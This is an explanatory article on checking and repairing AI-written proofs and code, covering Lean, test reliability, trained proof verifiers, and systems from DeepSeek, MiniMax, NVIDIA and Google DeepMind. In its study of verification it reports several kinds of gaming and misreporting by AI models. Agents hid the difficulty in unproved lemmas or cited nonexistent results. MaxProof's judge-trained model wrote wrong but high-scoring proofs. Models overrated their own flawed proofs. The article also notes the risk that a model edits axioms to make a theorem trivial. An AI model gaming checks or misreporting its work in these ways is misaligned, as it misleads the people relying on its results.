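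These results favour repair more than the earlier comparisons between unaided revision and fresh sampling did. Gu and colleagues' programming results with errors from hidden tests also favour repair. Running several independent chains with repair in each seems to be the most efficient use of a budget, with more chains when the problems are very hard.

### Proofs of open problems

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) used such loops on two sets of open questions, one drawn from problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators and the other from conjectures in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

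The basic agent runs several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro independently. Each copy edits its proof, receives Lean's error messages after every turn and, if the proof is unfinished when a session ends, records lessons from the attempt for later use. The full agent adds the specialised prover AlphaProof and an evolutionary search in which copies build on highly rated unfinished proofs. It solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of 492 OEIS conjectures.

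The basic agent later solved the same nine Erdős problems. It cost two to five times as much as the full agent on two of the harder ones, but less on most of the others. The comparison covered only problems the full agent had already solved, so it can't show whether the basic agent would have solved any of the other 344. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic agent with smaller models solved any of the nine. An exact checker helps little if the model never writes a proof close enough to repair.

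*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested a simple loop on the same 492 conjectures, with a limit of $50 each. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147, more than three times as many as the full agent had. It is a newer model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the result doesn't show that the simpler loop is better. But on a random sample of 100 conjectures, a more elaborate agent did no better than the simple one, and access to 476,000 mathematics papers didn't improve the results either. The share solved rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. None of these runs included fresh attempts without error messages, so they don't show how many of the proofs depended on repair.

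The failures show that the checker rejects false steps but accepts useless ones. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that in many unfinished proofs, the agent had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem, even when the prompt included an instruction not to. In other cases, the agent relied on nonexistent lemmas that it described as known results.

Kung and colleagues saw the same problem on one Putnam question. Lean accepted a plan whose subgoal was identical to a goal two levels above it, so the search looped. LEAP normally has a language model review each plan for progress. Without that review, it failed in eight runs on a problem that it solved within two runs when the review was included. The checker can therefore locate an error, but it can't show when a valid line of reasoning is worth abandoning.

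A checked proof also doesn't show how it was found. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI published results on ten open problems in August 2026, each with a Lean proof. Adamczewski points out that such announcements omit how many problems the model tried and how much people guided it. The check doesn't establish that a result is new, either. Erdős problem 397, one of several for which models had produced proofs, turned out to match a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

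### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean checks the theorem as written, which may differ from the one intended. In the pencil example, a model that leaves out the 15 pencils given away might formalise its answer as 12 × 8 = 96. Lean will accept a proof of that statement because it is true, but 96 is the wrong answer to the question.

Specialists make such mistakes too. Two of the Erdős problems referred only to "density", which has several technical meanings. After the agent found proofs for one meaning, Tsoukalas and colleagues concluded that other meanings were intended, and the agent then solved the corrected versions. The agent also solved a problem by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. For the OEIS conjectures, the agent first had to prove that the formal definition gave the right opening terms of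 the sequence. This check catches many wrong definitions, but not a misstated conjecture about a correctly defined sequence.

Leang and colleagues measured what happens without such a safeguard. Their system normally has a language model compare the formal statement with the original question before attempting a proof. With this judge, a version of the system produced checked proofs for 19 of the 30 AIME problems, and all 19 answers were right. Without it, the system produced 11 checked proofs, 5 of which certified a wrong answer. The numbers are small, but they show that e is zero only relative to the formal statement, so the overall guarantee is no better than the judge, which can make mistakes.

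Incorrect formal statements can also make a prover look worse than it is. Lin and colleagues examined a sample of problems that earlier provers had failed to solve and found that more than 80% had an incorrect formal statement. A model can use all its repair attempts on such a problem without having made a mistake.

The checking program also needs protection, because a model with access to its own computer could add an axiom or redefine a term to make the theorem trivial. Adamczewski's setup compiles each proof on a separate, clean system, compares the theorem with a protected copy and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. A second checker gave a total of 144 instead of 147, mainly because five conjectures had defective formal statements.

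An explanation in ordinary language can be unsound even when the statement is correct and its proof is valid. On the olympiad problems, Leang and colleagues found that the written solution did not always support the same conclusion as the Lean proof. They added another judge to send incomplete explanations back for revision.

### Tests that reject correct code

Software tests can check programs as Lean checks proofs, but they are less reliable. A test runs the program on one input and compares the output with an expected one. A program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. The expected output may also be wrong, especially if a model wrote the test. A correct program then fails, and the loop prompts the model to repair it. Such false alarms make the error introduction rate positive again.

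Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExeCRE*, try to detect unreliable tests before they enter the loop:

1. A model writes ten simple, slow programs for the problem. These brute-force solutions are often easier to get right than fast ones.
2. Software runs all ten on about 300 random inputs and records which outputs agree with the majority.
3. A statistical method estimates how reliable each program is from the pattern of agreement, without knowing the right outputs.
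4. The most reliable program supplies the expected outputs for new tests. If none is reliable enough, the loop uses only the tests that came with the problem.

ExeCRE was tested on 182 recent programming problems. With GPT-5.2, it produced an average of 14.0 misleading reports about correct code, compared with 113.2 for an earlier self-correction method. GPT-5.2 solved 62.7% of the problems with a single answer, 69.9% with the best competing method and 72.8% with ExeCRE.

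Revising programs against poor tests can give worse results than using no tests. With Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, ConTested, which revises programs and model-written tests together, solved 16.2% of the problems, compared with 27.4% for a single answer. Dong and colleagues ran ConTested without the stronger model or human feedback it was designed to use, so the result doesn't reflect its intended use. It does show that running code doesn't prevent bad revisions if the expected outputs come from the same weak model.

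ExeCRE reduces this risk but still depends on agreement among programs written by one model. Its statistical method can favour a minority that fits the overall pattern better than the majority does. But like a vote, it can't correct a mistake that all ten programs share, and when they share one, the loop will reject a correct solution.

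## Can a trained model stand in for an exact checker?

Mathematicians write most of their proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. Several laboratories have trained language models to judge these proofs. The models are called *generative verifiers* because they write out an analysis of a proof before giving a verdict. They can be used in the same loop of checking and repair as Lean, but they sometimes approve a wrong proof.

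### What false approvals cost

Suppose that a share p of a model's answers is right, and that the verifier passes a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. The share of passed answers that are right, called the verifier's *precision*, is then

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, precision is 67% if one answer in ten is right, but only 15% if one in a hundred is. The same verifier therefore becomes less trustworthy as the problems get harder. The formula can also be written as odds:

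right answers passed / wrong answers passed = p/(1 − p) × t/f

This verifier multiplies the odds by t/f = 18. Making it stricter raises precision only if f falls by a larger factor than t.

If the software returns the first answer that passes, drawing more samples makes it more likely that some answer passes but doesn't raise precision. Rejected answers don't improve later ones, so the first to pass has the same 15% chance of being right however many samples came before it. In the example, the chance of returning a right answer is 7% with 10 samples and 15% with 100, and it never goes higher. An exact checker would reach 63% with 100 samples. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives the ceiling set by precision and shows that false approvals lower the chance of success by at most N × f when there are N samples, so they do little harm as long as N is much smaller than 1/f.

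Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described the same limit for programs checked by incomplete tests in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They concluded that no amount of resampling would make a weak model as accurate as a single answer from a sufficiently strong one. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the success rate with imperfect selection levelled off at around 100 samples, while the share of problems with at least one correct sample kept rising past 95%.

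Repeated checks of the same answer can raise precision. If an answer must pass three independent checks, t³ and f³ replace t and f in the formula. If one answer in a hundred is right, precision then rises from 15% to 98%, and 73% of the right answers still pass. But this works only if the checks make different mistakes. Suppose that 1% of wrong answers contain a flaw that the verifier always misses, and that the rest of f comes from random errors. Three checks then give a precision of 42%, and further checks lower it, because they reject more right answers without catching any of those flaws.

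In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems. All 48 had critical errors, and GPT-5 approved 7 of them. Its verdicts were right 85% of the time, but its precision was zero because every proof it approved was wrong. Taking a majority of five verdicts did not solve this problem, and neither did showing GPT-5 a correct solution.

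### Stricter judges

Mahdavi and colleagues also measured how the wording of the prompt affects a judge. They gave Qwen3 30B three prompts and took the majority of five verdicts. One test used 204 contest proofs graded by people, few of them correct. The other used solutions to 19 problems with numerical answers, half of them right. *Recall* is the share of right proofs that pass, or t. Because half of the numerical solutions were right, their published precision and recall also give f:

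| Judge | Precision on proofs (%) | Recall on proofs (%) | t on numerical answers (%) | f on numerical answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prompt | 18 | 100 | 75 | 54 |
| Proof-grading prompt | 23 | 100 | 67 | 44 |
| Strict olympiad prompt | 58 | 87 | 16 | 8 |
| Proof-grading prompt, after training | 54 | 95 | 17 | 10 |
| Strict olympiad prompt, after training | 50 | 96 | 23 | 12 |

On the contest proofs, the strict prompt was clearly better than the general one. By the formula, it passed about a seventh as many wrong proofs while still passing 87% of the right ones. On the numerical problems, it passed fewer wrong solutions mainly because it rejected nearly everything, and t/f rose only from 1.4 to 1.8. Some rejections of solutions with the right number may have been fair, since the argument can still be faulty.

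Training the judge by reinforcement learning largely removed the difference between the two proof prompts but did not significantly raise precision on the numerical problems. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge had learned to recognise poor style, such as missing justifications, more than mathematical mistakes.

A judge can also score well on a poorly balanced test without understanding any mathematics. On another set of human-graded proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a rule that rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle" and otherwise approves it only if it contains a line of three dashes. The rule was right 65% of the time, and GPT-4.1 was right 61% of the time. The rule worked because models often fail at geometry, and because the OpenAI models that wrote many of the correct proofs separate sections with dashes.

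### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to check proofs

In November 2025, DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2 (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a model trained to write proofs and to judge them. To train the judge, called the verifier, experts first graded model-written proofs on three levels: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a proof with a fatal flaw. The verifier lists a proof's faults and then predicts the expert's score. Its reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two scores.

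Under this reward, a verifier that correctly scores a bad proof 0 receives the full reward even if the faults it lists don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before. If these ratings are right, the main benefit is to revision, which needs real faults to fix, rather than to choosing among finished proofs.

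The model that writes the proofs had a different weakness. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and judge it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They responded by rewarding honest self-assessment. The proof's score counts for 0.76 of the reward. The other 0.24 depends on how closely the model's score for its own proof matches the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. With the best possible rating, the rewards are:

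| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fatal flaw thus earns something, but finding and fixing it earns much more.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the grading:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
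2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault, also several times. An analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score.
4. If no check turns up a real fault, the proof gets a 1. In unclear cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

This procedure replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. Its weak point is step 4, which labels a flawed proof 1 if every analysis misses the flaw. Training on that label then teaches the verifier to approve similar flaws.

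### Refinement and search

Shao and colleagues tested refinement on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The model wrote and assessed a proof, then revised it until it gave itself full marks or had made eight attempts. They ran 32 such chains per problem. The average score of the final proofs rose substantially as they allowed more attempts, and the proof the model rated highest scored well above that average. However, the scores came from DeepSeek's own verifier, which had also supplied the training rewards, so some of the gain may reflect proofs that score well with that verifier without being more correct. The experiment had no control in which the model used the same amount of computation to write new proofs.

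The evidence from the large search is stronger because experts graded its results. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. In each later round, it took the 64 best proofs so far, paired each with eight analyses from its checks and wrote one revision per pair. The search ended after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 checks. The model solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems, for 35 of 42 points. It also scored 73.8% on the 2024 Chinese olympiad and 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and for the other problems the model could usually identify what was wrong with its proofs.

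Requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks is a strict test. If the checks are independent, a correct proof that passes each one 99% of the time has a 53% chance of passing them all, and one that passes each 90% of the time has almost no chance. The search can still succeed because a rejected proof stays in the pool, where revision can clarify any step that a check flagged.

### A verifier built to avoid false approvals

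The Chinese company MiniMax designed its verifier to avoid false approvals after an earlier training run went wrong. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained against a single judge learned to write proofs that scored well even when they were wrong. The proofs became about three times as long, most followed a fixed template, and phrases such as "it can be shown" replaced the hard steps. Of 30 proofs with perfect scores, a second judge rated 5 as correct, 15 as partly correct and 10 as wrong.

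The second judge also made mistakes. Among the proofs it rejected was one for an IMO problem about moving coins between six boxes. The model had correctly answered that the required position can be reached, but it left important claims unproved. The second judge gave the proof 0.05 out of 1 and wrongly concluded that the position can't be reached. Its reason was that if the coins in the boxes count for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the total always leaves the same remainder when divided by 2011. But one of the allowed moves takes a coin from the first box and adds two to the second, which changes the total by −1 + 4 = 3. The low score may have been fair, but the error the judge cited isn't in the proof. DeepSeek's meta-verifier is meant to catch this kind of mistake.

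MiniMax's new verifier discards malformed proofs, strips template phrases from the rest and has three judges score them. The lowest score becomes the reward. Chen and colleagues accept that this rejects some good proofs, because each wrongly rejected proof loses only one sample, while reinforcement learning amplifies whatever earned a bad proof its reward.

After training, a single model performs every step of the MaxProof search. It writes 32 proofs per problem and scores each four times, again keeping the lowest score. For up to ten rounds, it picks four promising proofs and revises each in two ways, once by repairing the listed errors and once by trying a different approach. The search stops early only if two proofs have full marks, since a single full mark could be a false approval. The model then compares the four best proofs in pairs to choose a winner.

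MaxProof scored 35 out of 42 on IMO 2025, the same as DeepSeekMath-V2, and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 US olympiad (USAMO). An expert review found that all nine submitted proofs with full marks were complete and correct. However, the published template for the verifier's prompt includes a reference solution. If the verifier was given one in the contest runs, the result is weak evidence of how well MaxProof would do on problems with no known solution.

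### Selection or revision?

A search like this can gain by choosing well among many proofs or by improving them. MaxProof's round-by-round scores partly separate the two. Adding up the best score in the pool for each problem gives:

| Points out of 42 | Single attempt | Best of 32 fresh proofs | Best after revision | Submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 27 | 24 | 35 | 35 |
| USAMO 2026 | 26 | 36 | 40 | 36 |

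On the IMO, even picking the best fresh proof for every problem would have scored only 24, so revision seems to account for the gain. On the USAMO, the same method would have scored 36. Revision raised the best available total to 40, but the final comparison selected a proof worth 2 points over one worth 6, apparently because of its style.

The split is only approximate. A single attempt at the IMO scored higher than the best of 32, so the two figures may come from different runs or grading. In their notes, Chen and colleagues credit revision for a perfect proof on one USAMO problem, but their table lists that proof among the fresh ones. They did not test whether 80 more fresh proofs would have done as well as the 80 revisions.

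NVIDIA's system for IMO 2026, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), provides a second comparison. It used three versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model, the standard one and two with further training. Together they wrote 384 proofs per problem. Two of them each checked every proof eight times, and a proof passed only if all 16 verdicts were perfect. If none passed, the system ran up to seven rounds of revision. The official graders gave it 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Three of its four full solutions were first-round proofs, and the other needed revision.

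Revision mattered more on the 30 problems that Moshkov and colleagues used for development, where the maximum score was 210. A jury of models from other companies did the grading:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Best-ranked of 128 fresh proofs from one version | 135 |
| Best-ranked of 256 fresh proofs from the same version | 139 |
| Same version, 128 fresh proofs and up to seven rounds of revision | 180 |
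| Best-ranked of 384 fresh proofs from three versions | 158 |
| Three versions, 384 fresh proofs and up to seven rounds of revision | 188 |

Doubling the number of fresh proofs added 4 points, while revision added about 45 for the single version and 30 for the three together. The budgets weren't equal, since seven rounds of revision can produce 896 extra proofs. But if every doubling added 4 points, 1,024 fresh proofs would score only about 147. The choice of problems also favoured revision, because ten of the 30 were included as "hard" problems after an earlier run first solved them in the third round or later.

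Proofs from a different model helped more than extra proofs from the same one. Adding 64 proofs from a second version raised the first version's score from 135 to 159. Doubling the number of proofs from the first version took about the same compute and added 4 points.

### Checks that share a blind spot

Moshkov and colleagues also measured how the passing rule affects the two error rates. They took 300 proofs from the development run, weighted towards difficult cases, and treated full marks from the outside jury as the truth. The table converts their results into t and f:

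| Rule for passing | t (%) | f (%) | t/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 verdicts from the version trained by reinforcement learning | 36 | 12.4 | 3 |
| All 8 from the version trained by imitation | 31 | 4.5 | 7 |
| All 16 from both versions | 19 | 1.1 | 17 |
| At least 14 of the 16 | 41 | 17.0 | 2 |
| At least 12 of the 16 | 69 | 25.4 | 3 |

Requiring both models to agree worked well because they made partly different mistakes. The model trained by imitation approved eight wrong proofs, and the other rejected six of them. Allowing just two dissenting verdicts removed most of the benefit.

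The jury did not give full marks to two of the 25 proofs that passed. One had only a small gap in formality. The other scored 0 because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument and a counterexample refuted its conclusion. All 16 verdicts had given that proof a perfect score, as did eight more from the third version of the model, so even requiring these judges to agree unanimously would not have exposed the error.

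Judges from different companies can also make the same mistake. Moshkov and colleagues' own verifier and the outside jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 both gave the IMO submission about 32 points instead of 30, with too much credit on the two problems that the system failed to solve. This casts some doubt on the development scores, which came from the same jury.

### From contests to research

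The strictest rule in the table multiplies the odds by 17, about the same as in the example at the start of this section. If one proof in a hundred were right, about 15% of the proofs the rule passed would be right. Its f might be lower on ordinary proofs, since the test set contained many difficult ones, but the problem remains that correct proofs are rare in research.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini, shows the effect in practice. One part of Aletheia writes a solution, a second checks it and a third revises it, until the checker approves or the attempts run out. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) write that they separated the checking step because a model often recognised flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest that training may encourage models to bluff, or that a long chain of thought may make a wrong conclusion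 look better supported than it is. Either explanation would also fit DeepSeek's finding about proofs written and judged in one go.

Human experts graded Aletheia's work, and its precision fell as the problems became harder:

- On 30 olympiad-level problems, it returned 29 solutions, which earned 96% of the available marks.
- On exercises at doctoral level, it answered fewer than 60% of the problems, and just over 82% of those answers were right.
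- On 700 Erdős problems listed as open, it returned 212 solutions as potentially correct. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report clear verdicts on 200 of them, of which 63 (31.5%) were technically correct and 137 fundamentally flawed.

The three tests used different versions of the underlying model, so difficulty may not explain the whole decline. On the first two tests, Aletheia beat the same model without the separate checker at similar or larger amounts of compute. But Feng and colleagues could not control Aletheia's compute exactly, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of checking from that of revision.

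Some errors are hard for even a newer verifier to detect. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines a solution by Aletheia to a research problem. The first proof in the solution contained a hidden fatal error, and the second proof relied on the first. GPT-5.4 had difficulty constructing a precise refutation, partly because searches turned up few counterexamples.

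*QED* (2026) reports a much better result on research problems proposed by experts. Its verifier, run on GPT-5.5 and kept separate from the model writing the proofs, accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts in the relevant fields agreed with all 17. The paper calls this a false-positive rate of zero, but it is a precision of 100%. Calculating f would require knowing how many of the 214 proofs were wrong. With only 17 cases, the true precision could be as low as about 84%. Even so, this is good evidence that a trained model can sometimes filter research proofs well.

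An exact checker would have rejected the 137 flawed Erdős solutions if someone had translated them into Lean. But 50 of the other 63 validly answered a question that Erdős did not mean to ask, often a trivial one, and Lean accepts such proofs too. Only 13 of the 200 solutions (6.5%) correctly addressed the intended problem, and for 9 of them the answer was already in the literature.
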